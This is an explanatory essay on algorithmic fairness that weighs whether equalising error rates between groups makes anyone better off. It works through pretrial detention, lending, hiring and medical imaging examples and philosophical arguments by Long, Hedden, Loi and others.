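Whether a rule with equal error rates is Pareto efficient can depend heavily on who the victims of crime are. Suppose detention does 1 unit of harm to a defendant and a crime does 4 units of harm to its victim, so the best threshold for detention is a 25% risk of crime. To equalise its false positive rates, a court has to release 100 defendants from group A with a 30% risk and detain 100 from group B with a 20% risk. The released defendants avoid 100 units of harm but commit 30 crimes, which do 120 units of harm. The newly detained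 defendants suffer 100 units of harm, but their detention prevents 20 crimes, which would have done 80.

If all the victims belong to the offender's own group, each group is 20 units worse off, and the single threshold strongly dominates the equal-FPR rule. But if half of the victims belong to the other group, group A avoids 100 units of detention, suffers 60 from its own members' crimes, and is spared 40 from crimes by members of group B. Group A gains 80 units in total and group B loses 120, so neither rule dominates.

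The equal-FPR rule is no longer Pareto dominated once more than 10% of the victims come from the other group. Total harm still rises by 40 units in every case, so the rule is undominated only because one group bears part of the harm that comes with the other's gain. If we treat victims and defendants as separate parties, efficiency is even easier to achieve, since any change in who goes to jail will help some of them and hurt others. The Pareto test therefore rules out much less in pretrial detention than in medicine.

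### When people respond to the rule

So far, the base rates have been fixed, but a rule that punishes people may change how many of them offend. In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) use a simple model of crime to show that a court can then need equal error rates to minimise crime.

In the model, each person decides whether to commit a crime, and a court then sees some evidence and decides whether to convict. People differ in what they would gain from crime compared with their best lawful alternative, and the distribution of these gains can differ between groups. The evidence depends only on whether the person committed the crime. Someone offends if

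TPR − FPR ≤ gain from crime / penalty,

where the TPR is the chance that the court convicts a guilty person and the FPR is the chance that it convicts an innocent one. The difference between them is what deters people. A high TPR alone is not enough, because people who expect a conviction whatever they do have no reason to obey the law.

The invented figures below show how strong the evidence is likely to be against guilty and innocent people.

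| Evidence | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 70% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% |
| Strong | 50% | 10% |

If the court convicts only on strong evidence, it convicts 50% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, a difference of 40 percentage points. If it also convicts on medium evidence, the rates are 80% and 30%, a difference of 50 points. If it convicts everyone, the difference is zero. The second rule therefore deters the most people in every group, whatever they stand to gain from crime. A court that wants to minimize crime will use it for both groups, which gives each an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 20%.

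A court that required the same probability of guilt in each group would do worse. Suppose it convicts anyone who is more likely than not to be guilty, and 30% of one group offends. Medium evidence then implies only a 39% chance of guilt, so the court convicts only on strong evidence and deters fewer people than it could. In a group where 80% offend, even weak evidence implies a 53% chance of guilt, so the court would convict everyone in the group and nobody in it would have a reason to stay innocent. Jung and colleagues explain that a group's crime rate is useful evidence about a person, but the person can't control it, so a court that relies on it distorts the incentive to obey the law.

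The equal-rate rule achieves the lowest possible crime rate in each group, so neither group is made less safe to protect the other. But the court's objective counts only crimes, so wrongful convictions matter only through their effect on deterrence. In the group with a 30% crime rate, the rule that best deters crime convicts people on medium evidence even though most of them are innocent. Someone who puts enough weight on wrongful convictions would prefer a different rule, so the result doesn't establish that equal error rates minimise harm.

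Jung and colleagues extend the model to police who investigate some groups more than others. Under similar assumptions, the best rule equalises error rates among the people whom the police investigate, though the rates can still differ among all members of each group. The result also requires evidence that is about equally informative in every group. If a court could identify guilt perfectly in one group but not in another, the best rule would make no errors in the first and some in the second. The model is also about whether someone has committed a crime, which is a choice. Pretrial risk tools predict future crimes from factors that include age, which nobody can choose, so the argument applies less well to these tools.

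### Changing the stakes

In Jung and colleagues' model, the groups can still have different crime rates, and equal error rates then imply different PPVs, by Chouldechova's identity. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) removes this conflict by also changing the stakes of the decision, such as the size of a fine. Its method first equalises the error rates, using lotteries where needed, and then sets different stakes for each group so that the same share of each group complies. Both groups then have the same base rate, error rates and PPV.

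For example, suppose the court uses the rule above, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%, and imposes a fine of $1,000. Offending raises a person's chance of conviction by 50 percentage points, and so raises their expected fine by $500. If gains from the offence are spread evenly between zero and $1,000 in group A and between zero and $2,000 in group B, then 50% of A and 75% of B will offend. The PPV is 73% in A and 89% in B. Doubling the fine for group B reduces its offending to 50%, and the PPV becomes 73% in both groups. But everyone convicted in group B, including the innocent, now pays twice as much as people convicted in group A.

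The paper shows that equal error rates, equal PPV, equal stakes and a further condition on incentives cannot always hold together, although they can in a broad range of circumstances. It neither recommends unequal stakes nor shows that they are efficient. In the example, the higher fine protects potential victims but burdens group B, so neither system of fines dominates the other. If the evidence is better for one group, the first step also discards some of that evidence.

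### Effects over time

A decision can also affect a person's later prospects. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies lending in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. It finds that equal opportunity can raise a disadvantaged group's average score more than the lender's own rule would. But equal opportunity can also lead to so many loans that the group's average ends up lower than under the lender's rule, or even lower than it was before the loans.

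Suppose repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the lender four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the lender will lend only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. People with a chance between two-thirds and 80% would benefit from loans that the lender doesn't want to make.

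Suppose a group has 100 people with an 85% chance of repaying a loan, 100 with a 75% chance and 100 with a 50% chance. Without an equality constraint, the lender gives loans only to the people at 85%, whose scores rise by about 41 points on average. If a constraint leads the lender to include the people at 75%, their scores rise by about 19 points on average, and the whole group's total gain grows from 4,125 points to 6,000. If the constraint also brings in the people at 50%, their scores fall by an average of 37.5 points, and the group's total gain drops to 2,250, less than without any constraint.

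A moderate constraint therefore helps this group at the lender's expense, and the result is efficient if the lender's profits count. A stronger constraint can hurt both the lender and the group. The point at which it starts to hurt the group depends on how default affects borrowers. Jung and colleagues similarly note that in models of this kind, many common fairness constraints can do good or harm in the long term, depending on how decisions affect people's later characteristics.

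### When the labels are wrong

The rule that is most accurate on the data may not be the most accurate in reality. Jung and colleagues mention evidence that minorities are arrested for some drug offences at much higher rates, although the offences seem to be more evenly spread. An algorithm that learns from arrests will count many offenders in the less heavily policed group as innocent.

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that an equality constraint can correct some errors of this kind. Suppose an employer is hiring from two groups, A and B. Each has 50 strong applicants, 80% of whom would do the job well, and 50 weak applicants, 20% of whom would. The best rule hires the strong applicants from both groups. But the employer's records wrongly list a random half of B's good workers as failures, so the recorded success rate for strong applicants is 40% in B and 80%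 in A.

| | Most accurate rule in the records | Same, with equal TPRs |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom the employer hires** | Strong applicants in A only | Strong applicants in A and B |
| **Errors according to the records** (A, B) | 20, 25 | 20, 35 |
| **Real errors** (A, B) | 20, 50 | 20, 20 |

The constraint works because the mistakes in the records do not distort the TPR. Strong applicants make up 80% of group B's good workers, and they still make up 80% of those recorded as good when half of those workers are missing from the records at random, so the employer finds that hiring the strong applicants in both groups gives equal TPRs. The constraint adds ten errors according to the records, but it actually removes 30 errors from group B and adds none to group A. The equal-TPR rule therefore dominates the rule that seemed more accurate. In an experiment that relied on the same records, this improvement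 would appear as a loss of accuracy.

Equalised odds constrains both rates, and checking it against these records would have ruled out the best policy. Many of B's good workers are recorded as failures, so hiring the strong applicants appears to give an FPR of 40% in B and 20% in A.

Even the constraint on the TPR can fail. If group B were more than three times as large as group A, the employer would make the fewest recorded errors by hiring nobody, which also equalises the TPRs. The constraint also requires the mistakes in the records to be unrelated to the features that the rule uses. If police made fewer arrests in some neighbourhoods and the algorithm used people's addresses, the recorded TPRs would be wrong. Finally, the best rule must have equal TPRs, as it does here because the two groups are equally qualified and equally easy to assess. If the groups really differed, the constraint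 could introduce new errors while removing those caused by the records.

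## Do trained systems level down in practice?

Some image classifiers make worse predictions for every group after their designers try to equalise error rates. But in several experiments on tabular data, predictions improved for one group and worsened for another, and in some the total loss was too small to measure. The experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used models such as decision trees and mid-sized image networks, so the results may not apply to newer, large pretrained models.

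### Three sources of loss

The equality constraint is only one reason a trained system can lose accuracy. The constraint may exclude the best rule, as it did in the clinic example, and that loss would remain even with perfect risk estimates. The training method may also produce a worse score than the data allow. Finite data cause errors too, because a system can learn its training examples perfectly and still make many mistakes on new people, especially people from a group with few examples.

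Small samples also make the gap hard to measure. Suppose a system finds 70% of sick people in both groups, and the test set contains 50 sick people from each. The measured TPRs will differ by ten percentage points or more about a third of the time, by chance alone. A designer who adjusts the system to remove that difference will make the true TPRs unequal.

Cruz and Hardt's comparison of post-processing with other methods separates the first two losses. Post-processing one model to different gaps in error rates between groups gives a curve of accuracy against the gap, and the fall in accuracy along the curve is the loss due to the constraint for that model. If another method reaches the same gap with lower accuracy, the extra loss comes from the method. Finite data probably mattered little, since the five census tasks had between 600,000 and 2.3 million rows.

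No method beat the curve, and some fell far below it. One of these, "learned fair representations", re-encodes the data before training to obscure group membership. It closed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy. But building fairness into training did not always make the score worse. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after Cruz and Hardt removed the effect of any constraint was one trained with a fairness method.

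### What the gap hides

Most papers in this field, including Cruz and Hardt's, report overall accuracy and the gap between groups. Readers cannot tell from these two figures whether a system levels down. Suppose two groups each have 100 sick and 900 healthy members, and a hospital is considering two replacements for its current system. As in the clinic, a missed case does 9 units of harm and a needless test does 1.

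| | Current system | Replacement 1 | Replacement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TPR** (groups 1, 2) | 80%, 70% | 76%, 74% | 62%, 60% |
| **Needless tests** (groups 1, 2) | 75, 75 | 95, 95 | 81, 81 |
| **TPR gap** | 10 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| **Overall accuracy** | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| **Harm** (groups 1, 2) | 255, 345 | 311, 329 | 423, 441 |

The two replacements have the same gap and accuracy, so a paper that gave only those figures would describe them identically. Replacement 1 helps group 2 but harms group 1, while replacement 2 harms both groups.

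*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* criticises this style of reporting because it hides who gains and who loses, and the paper gives the results of its own test runs for each group. One set of runs used the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with deeper decision trees than the original. The data came from the Adult dataset, census records that researchers use to predict income. The runs imposed demographic parity, equal TPRs and equal true negative rates (equivalent to equal FPRs) one at a time. Each time, the constrained rate rose in the group where it had been lower and fell in the other. A run of IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, had the same result, although the paper's text and caption name different datasets for that run.

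The paper calls these results levelling down. If levelling down means that nobody gains, the results are not examples of it, because the lower rate improved. But the runs do not show that the group whose rate rose was better off overall, since a higher TPR often comes with more false positives. The paper objects that a designer could have raised the lower rate without reducing the higher one, which would be a good reason to look for a better rule.

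Hu and Chen also track each group separately on the Adult data. They train a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, and gradually tighten a limit on inequality between women and men. They measure each group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a favourable prediction. As the limit tightens, the boundary moves past one person after another, so each group's welfare rises or falls in steps. At some points, a tighter limit is Pareto dominated by a slightly looser one. In some ranges, tightening the limit changes nobody's prediction and only increases the decision maker's loss.

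This is weaker evidence against equal error rates than it may seem. The limit applies to the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary, which stands in for the gap in error rates because it is easier to optimise. Hu and Chen's central result also compares limits that differ only slightly. A tight limit can be worse for both groups than a slightly looser one and still leave one group better off than no limit would.

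### Celebrity photographs

The best-known evidence of levelling down comes from Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They tested seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and compared each method with an ordinary classifier of the same design. The classifiers predicted 13 attributes, such as glasses, hats and blond hair, and the two groups were people the dataset labels as male and everyone else.

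The table gives averages over the 13 attributes, before and after each method, in per cent (percentage points for the gap). "Higher" and "lower" refer to whichever group had the higher or lower figure for each attribute.

| Method | TPR gap | Higher TPR | Lower TPR | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training data | 15.2 → 7.7 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 89.5 → 89.1 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 15.2 → 15.1 | 72.3 → 70.1 | 57.1 → 55.1 | 89.5 → 89.4 |
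| Domain-independent model | 15.2 → 9.6 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 89.5 → 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 15.2 → 18.9 | 72.3 → 59.6 | 57.1 → 40.7 | 89.5 → 88.1 |
| Adding generated images | 12.5 → 9.1 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 90.1 → 89.9 |
| Penalty on the TPR gap | 12.5 → 3.8 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 90.1 → 87.9 |
| FairMixup | 8.0 → 3.6 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 91.4 → 86.4 |

All seven methods lowered accuracy in the worse-predicted group. Six also lowered it in the better-predicted group, and the seventh, domain-discriminative training, raised it there by only 0.03 points. If every error does the same harm, those six methods left both groups worse off.

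The results for TPRs are more mixed. The penalty and FairMixup clearly levelled down, because each left even the higher TPR below where the lower one had started. But reweighting moved the two rates towards each other, and the domain-independent model raised both. That model lost accuracy because it made more false positives, so someone who thought misses were much worse than false alarms might count it as an improvement for everyone. Two of the methods did not usefully narrow the gap, and adversarial training widened it.

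Zietlow and colleagues write that the best-performing groups lose the most. This is true of the TPR under most of the methods, but the worse-predicted group lost more accuracy under five of the seven. With the penalty, for example, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for the worse-predicted group and by only 0.04 for the other. The penalty shrank the gap in TPRs by more than two-thirds but widened the gap in accuracy by half.

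### Why penalties fail in high-capacity models

A model's capacity is the range of patterns that it can fit. Zietlow and colleagues argue that most fairness methods suit low-capacity models, such as linear rules, and fail in large neural networks. Their argument splits a group's error into three parts:

- Noise (*N*) is error that no model could avoid, because similar cases have different labels.
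- Bias (*B*) is error that remains because the model cannot represent the right pattern.
- Variance (*V*) is error that arises because the model learned from one particular sample of data.

The gap in error between groups A and B is then

gap = |(*N*A + *B*A + *V*A) − (*N*B + *B*B + *V*B)|.

In a low-capacity model, noise and bias make up most of the error. Both are visible in the training data, so a designer who equalises the training errors will roughly equalise the errors on new people too.

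A large image network can fit almost any set of training labels, even random ones, so its bias is close to zero. The noise term also disappears, because most image datasets keep only one label per picture, so there is no disagreement between labels. That leaves a gap of about |*V*A − *V*B|, which cannot be detected from the training data.

The penalty in the table is the squared difference between the two groups' average scores among people who have the attribute. Once the network gives all of those people in the training data a score close to 1, the penalty is close to zero. On new photographs, the same network may still detect the attribute in 74% of the people who have it in one group and 61% in the other.

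This explains why the penalty does not fix the network's mistakes on new photographs, but the gap on those photographs did shrink. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty may act like random noise during training and make all predictions worse. Worse predictions can have a smaller gap, and predictions made by coin toss have none. They offer this as a possible explanation and do not claim that their experiments establish it.

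The argument depends on near-zero training error, not on the use of photographs. It would also apply to a language model fine-tuned until it fitted a small labelled dataset perfectly, but not to a large model that still made many errors on its training data. A designer can avoid the problem by measuring the gap on examples not used in training, as Cruz and Hardt did when they chose their thresholds.

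If the gap comes from variance, better data should help. Zietlow and colleagues trained a classifier on additional synthetic photographs, made by blending the features of similar real ones. Average accuracy rose from 94.5% to 94.6% in the better-predicted group and from 90.1% to 90.4% in the other. But the lower of the two groups' true positive rates (TPRs) fell by three points, and the TPR gap grew from 12.5 to 15.1 points. Anyone comparing methods by that gap alone would have preferred FairMixup, which lowered accuracy by several points in both groups.

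More data of the same kind may not help the people for whom the system works worst. In another experiment, Zietlow and colleagues divided people into four groups, by the male label and by whether they had the attribute. When they trained an ordinary classifier on 160,000 photographs instead of 10,000, overall accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.4%, but accuracy in the worst group stayed at about 62%. Concentrating the synthetic photographs on whichever group was doing worst raised the worst group's accuracy to 68% and cut the TPR gap from 22 points to 12, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. So an ordinary trade-off, in which one group gains and others lose, can also occur in a high-capacity model.

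### Chest X-rays

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) tested nine methods on two large public collections of chest X-rays. It reports results for each group, with patients grouped by race and ethnicity, by sex and by age. The main task was to predict "No Finding", meaning that the X-ray shows no disease. A false positive on this task is therefore a missed diagnosis, which can be fatal.

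Four of the methods aimed at equalised odds. Zhang and colleagues examined three of these closely by gradually increasing the weight of the equality term during training. All three reached equalised odds when the weight was large enough, but increasing it did not improve performance for any group. Whenever the true positive rate rose, the true negative rate fell. At the weights that closed the gap, the scores were less well calibrated and much worse at separating healthy from sick patients.

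Some of this loss must come from the training method. Zhang and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well a score separates patients. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Moving a threshold does not change a group's AUROC, because the order of the scores stays the same. The AUROC fell here because training produced a worse score. They did not test post-processing, so their experiment cannot show how much of the harm a hospital could have avoided by keeping the original score and changing the thresholds.

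A hospital that chose its model by the results for the worst-off group would not have picked these degraded systems. When Zhang and colleagues selected models by the lowest AUROC of any group, they ended up with models trained with small weights on equality, and the gaps in error rates remained. Three other methods were designed to improve results for the worst-off group directly, but none did better than balancing the training data so that each group appeared equally often.

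The study also gives a medical example of inframarginality. At a shared threshold, the ordinary classifier missed disease more often in Black patients than in white patients, but it also correctly identified healthy patients more often when they were Black. AUROC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. This pattern is expected when a well-calibrated score has different distributions in the two groups, so the gap in missed diagnoses does not by itself show that the score was worse for Black patients. Missed diagnoses still harm patients, and a hospital might choose a more cautious threshold for everyone in response.

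The labels are a weakness of the experiment. A computer program extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and earlier checks had found the program unreliable for "No Finding". On one of the two collections, its F1 score, which combines the PPV and the TPR, was only 54%. If the labels are wrong more often for some groups than for others, the measured error rates and the gaps between them are wrong too.

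A later review, *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), notes that researchers have also found levelling down in language processing. It urges authors to report performance on average and for both advantaged and disadvantaged groups, because the gap can shrink even when performance falls for every group.

### Bail decisions

When the score is fixed, any loss comes from moving the thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this loss for bail decisions, using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County. They built their own model, without race as an input, to estimate the risk of arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants.

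With a single threshold, the false positive rate was 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants. Equalising the two rates would mean an estimated 7% more violent crime by released defendants, and 14% of the people in jail would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Equalising detention rates instead would raise these figures to 9% and 17%.

Both rules detain 300 of every 1,000 defendants, but the rule that equalizes false positive rates detains 42 lower-risk people in place of 42 higher-risk people. Because the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants, the 42 people who go free are Black and the 42 detained in their place are white.

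One group therefore gains as defendants and the other loses. Whether both groups would be worse off overall depends on who the victims of the additional crimes are, and the estimate does not break down the victims by race.

### Public services with limited places

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found much smaller losses of accuracy in four services that can each help only a fixed number of people or cases.

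| Service | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | White and non-white |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Limited by staff | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador | 10,000 students | Over-age students and others |
| Help for school projects at risk of missing their funding target | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

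The first three came from work with public agencies, and the fourth was a hypothetical programme based on public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose. In all four, the most accurate models had unequal TPRs. The better-served group's TPR was 50% higher in the mental health programme, and the disparity reached 250% in the student programme.

Rodolfa and colleagues equalised the TPRs by setting a separate threshold for each group while keeping the number of places fixed. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period. This is a harder test than reusing the same data, because it includes errors from finite data and from changes over time. The adjustment removed most of the disparity, and the PPV changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

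One percentage point is five people out of 500 in the mental health programme, where about half of those selected would otherwise have gone to jail within a year. In the student programme, it is 100 students out of 10,000. The differences were not statistically significant, but the student data covered only a few time periods, so the test could have missed a modest loss.

Rodolfa and colleagues report the ratio between the groups' TPRs and not the change in each, but the direction of the changes follows from their other results. Because the number of places is fixed, an unchanged PPV means that the programme reaches the same number of people in need. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups are heading for jail, and the programme reaches 30 in one group and 20 in the other. If it still reaches 50 in total after equalising the TPRs, it must reach 25 in each group. It then reaches five fewer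 people in need in the better-served group and five more in the other, which is redistribution rather than levelling down.

The loss is small when the people who lose their places are about as likely to need help as the people who replace them. This is plausible when many people near the cut-off have similar risks. The condition fails when the service has much poorer information about one group. Bachmat and Livni Navon showed that equal opportunity can waste most of the places in that situation. The result is also less reliable for small groups. In the mental health data, the adjustment brought the TPRs of Black and white residents close to equality, but the results for Hispanic residents, who were about 11% of each cohort, varied much more from one period to the next.

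## Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

It may be worth giving up some accuracy to equalise error rates if unequal rates are unfair in themselves. Otherwise, a clinic that makes its patients worse off to equalise them does so without making its decisions any fairer. Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves and thinks the same reasoning applies to false negative rates. Long denies that the gap in COMPAS's error rates makes it unfair, but does not defend COMPAS as fair.

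### The grading case

A teacher grades two sections of a course, with 30 students in each. Every paper deserves either an A or a B. The teacher's B grades are correct 80% of the time in both sections. Getting a B counts as being flagged, so a false positive is a paper that deserves an A but gets a B.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
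| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| A papers that get a B | 2 | 4 |
| **FPR** | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote a paper that deserved an A and got a B. He complains that the grading was unfair to his section, because students there with A papers were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not that his section was treated unfairly. If he had handed in the same paper in section 1, the teacher would have treated it the same way, and a B would still have had a 20% chance of being wrong.

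Long turns this into an argument with three premises:

1. A higher FPR gives the members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to a group with a lower one.
2. If an inequality gives people no reason to wish they were in another group, they cannot complain that it makes the procedure unfair to them.
3. If nobody in a group has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to that group.

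It follows that an unequal FPR does not by itself make a procedure unfair to a group. To support the first premise, Long imagines that the teacher grades section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which only nine are right. The FPR in section 1 rises to 15%, still well below the 40% in section 2. Filbert should now be glad to be in section 2, despite its higher FPR.

Long's numbers are flawed because they make the Bs equally reliable in both sections, but not the As. In section 1, 18 of the 20 As are right, compared with six of the ten in section 2. Larger sections of 90 students each solve the problem. Suppose 30 papers deserve a B in section 1 and 60 in section 2, and both grades are right 80% of the time in both sections. The teacher then gives 20 Bs in section 1 and 70 in section 2, and the FPRs are 7% and 47%. The gap is even wider than in Long's example, and Filbert still has no reason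 to want to switch.

Long suggests that equal error rates seem fair because people are thinking of a lottery. Suppose 50 men and 100 women all fit in the cave, the organisers know this, and there are only 120 places. Everyone should have the same 20% chance of missing out, so men and women should face the same rate of needless exclusion. But when the organisers have only stride length to go on, they don't know who fits, so they can't hold a lottery among those people. Equal rates would instead require separate thresholds for men and women.

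### What equal rates would recommend

Long's second argument is that if an unequal FPR were unfair, fairness would always give us some reason, even a weak one, to set a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate. The teacher would have a reason to raise some grades in section 2 just because more students there wrote B papers. Long thinks there is no such reason at all.

The argument is stronger when the flag brings a benefit. Suppose officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of a new arrest. With ProPublica's threshold, Black people who were not rearrested would be more likely to receive money than white people who were not rearrested. To equalise the false positive rates, officials would have to refuse some Black people while paying white people with the same risk.

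Equalising the FNRs would also require the officials to favour white people, because COMPAS misses a larger share of the white people who are later rearrested. A defender of error-rate parity therefore can't avoid this result by arguing that the FNR matters more here because the aim is to reach people who need the money. In the dispute over bail, equal FPRs would have meant jailing fewer Black defendants, which many people wanted for other reasons. Long thinks this made the criterion look better than it is.

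Long does accept that error rates can matter indirectly. Each needless detention may do more harm in a community where many harmless people are already in jail, and that would justify a higher threshold there. Outsiders may draw damaging conclusions about a group from its high false positive rate. A gap in error rates can also be a sign of unfairness elsewhere. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score calibrated for arrests will overstate their risk of committing crimes.

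The harm to a community depends on how many harmless people the court jails there, whatever happens elsewhere. That harm is therefore a reason to lower a group's FPR, but not to make it equal to another group's.

### Coins and rooms

The sections in the grading case have different base rates, but *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) shows that a fair algorithm can have unequal error rates even when base rates are equal. In the paper's example, each person is given a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and is then assigned at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. For simplicity, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

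| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted to get heads | 12, with a 75% chance | 10, with a 60% chance |
| People predicted to get tails | 8, with a 12.5% chance | 10, with a 40% chance |
| **Base rate** | 50% | 50% |
| **FPR** | 30% | 40% |
| **FNR** | 10% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. It makes more errors of both kinds in room B because the coins there are closer to 50%. Hedden lists 11 statistical criteria that might be necessary for fairness, and the algorithm violates all except calibration. If the algorithm is perfectly fair, as Hedden thinks, then violating the other ten is not even slightly unfair in itself.

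One objection is that predictions about coins don't affect anyone. Hedden answers that we could attach payoffs to the predictions without making them unfair to either room. The argument also doesn't depend on the coins being distributed at random. We could take real borrowers, whose chances of default may partly reflect past injustice, and assign them to rooms at random. The way they came to have those chances would be unfair, but the algorithm would not be unfair to anyone because of their room.

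Hedden acknowledges that rooms are unlike races. People have not historically been oppressed because of the room they were in, and being in a room doesn't change how a coin lands. But Hedden needs only one fair algorithm with unequal error rates to show that fairness doesn't always require equal ones. The example doesn't rule out the narrower view that fairness requires equal error rates only between groups that matter socially.

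### Groups that matter socially

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) defends a principle of this kind. It requires that equally deserving people have the same expected benefit whichever "socially salient" group they belong to. Socially salient groups, such as races and religions, shape how people interact in many areas of life. People are equally deserving if they are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes, such as need or effort. The principle requires equalised odds if the decision is what benefits people and the predicted property is what makes them deserving. In other cases it may require equal predictive values, or neither.

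They adapt Long's grading case to a course with 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. The teacher gives a B to 300 Buddhists and only three Muslims. Each grade is right two-thirds of the time in both groups. But only two of the 102 Buddhists who wrote A papers get an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who wrote A papers.

This seems much more unfair than what happened to Filbert, but there may be another reason for that. A teacher who read nothing and gave every Buddhist a B and every Muslim an A would be right about 201 students in each group, compared with 202 for the teacher in the example. The figures are therefore what we would expect if the teacher graded almost entirely by religion. If so, a Buddhist student would have an excellent reason to wish to be Muslim, and Long could agree that the grading was unfair.

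The two sides disagree about a teacher who produces the same figures without considering religion. Loi and colleagues suggest that the teacher might be worse at grading young students, who might be more common in one religious group. They think the inequality is still a moral concern if the link between age and religion is a stable feature of society. They also consider it unfair, at least to some degree, if courts convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, even if race is not the cause.

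Loi and colleagues base this judgement on intuition and on how well the principle fits other cases, and do not try to derive it from anything more fundamental. Long asks whether the same person would have fared better in another group, while Loi and colleagues compare the prospects of typical, equally deserving members of each group. Someone who accepts Long's comparison will not be persuaded by theirs, because group averages can differ even when no one would have fared differently in another group.

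Loi and colleagues also accept a result like the one Long finds absurd. Suppose a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early, and only these children deserve it. The principle then requires equalised odds. If Black children are more likely to leave school early, they will on average need the cash more than white children do, both among those who receive it and among those who are turned down. Loi and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive, but argue that violating either equalised odds or equal predictive values is counterintuitive too.

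### Evidence that misleads

Filbert's section has no effect on his paper, but a defendant's race may have affected the record that the court sees. This challenges Long's premise that a higher FPR gives nobody a reason to prefer another group. The philosopher David Gray Grant defends a revised version of equalised odds as a requirement of procedural fairness. His version depends on whether people qualify for a decision when it is made. For bail, qualifying could mean that a defendant's real risk is below the threshold, whatever the defendant later does. Defendants who qualify for release should have the same chance of getting it whatever their group, and the same applies among those who do not qualify.

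Hedden's coins are not a counterexample to this version. If a coin with a 60% chance of heads lands tails, the algorithm was still right that its chance of heads was above 50%. The algorithm classifies everyone correctly in this sense, so its error rates are zero in both rooms.

Grant is concerned about evidence that makes disadvantaged people look less qualified than they are, and so counts against them even when they do qualify. For example, some risk factors for reoffending largely measure how few legal ways a person has had to earn a living. Employers may judge job applicants by the prestige of their university, and lenders may judge loan applicants by their wealth.

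An invented example shows how such evidence could make a court unfair. Suppose the court jails anyone whose estimated risk is above 25%. Two groups each contain 60 defendants with a real risk of 10% and 40 with a real risk of 40%, but the court knows only who has a job. In group A, all the low-risk defendants have jobs and none of the high-risk ones do. Group B is the same, except that discrimination by employers has left half the low-risk defendants jobless. Jobless defendants have an average risk of 40% in group A and 27% in group B, so the court jails them all. It jails none of the low-risk defendants in group A and half of those in group B.

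The court has made the best use of its evidence and applied one threshold to everybody. Yet the 30 low-risk defendants in jail have a reason to wish they belonged to group A, because they would then have had jobs. Long could reply that the unfairness comes from the employers and the poor evidence, and that the error rates only reveal it. Either way, the court should look for better evidence, which would help these defendants without harming anyone.

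Grant's criterion is hard to apply because nobody can observe a defendant's real risk, and Grant accepts that we cannot always know whether a procedure is fair. The ordinary FPR is a poor substitute because it can differ between groups even when the court knows everyone's real risk, so a court that met Grant's criterion might still fail ProPublica's test.

### Equal claims and equal chances

Another defence draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, this is impossible, and the best substitute is a lottery that gives them equal chances. Sune Holm applies this to classifiers. If all defendants who would not reoffend have an equal claim to release, they should have an equal chance of it, and Holm thinks equal FPRs give them that. If a group's FPR were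 each harmless member's chance of detention, people in a group with a high FPR would have good reason to prefer being in another group.

Castro and Loi (2023) reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that the FPR is the fraction of a group's harmless members who are flagged, not any individual's chance of being flagged. Most classifiers always give the same answer for the same data, so once the data are fixed, a person's chance of being flagged is zero or one. Rates that are equal between large groups can also be unequal between smaller groups within them. Suppose there are 100 harmless people in each combination of race and sex, and a court wrongly flags 40 Black women, 40 white men and nobody else. The FPR is 20% for women, men, Black people and white people, but 40% for Black women.

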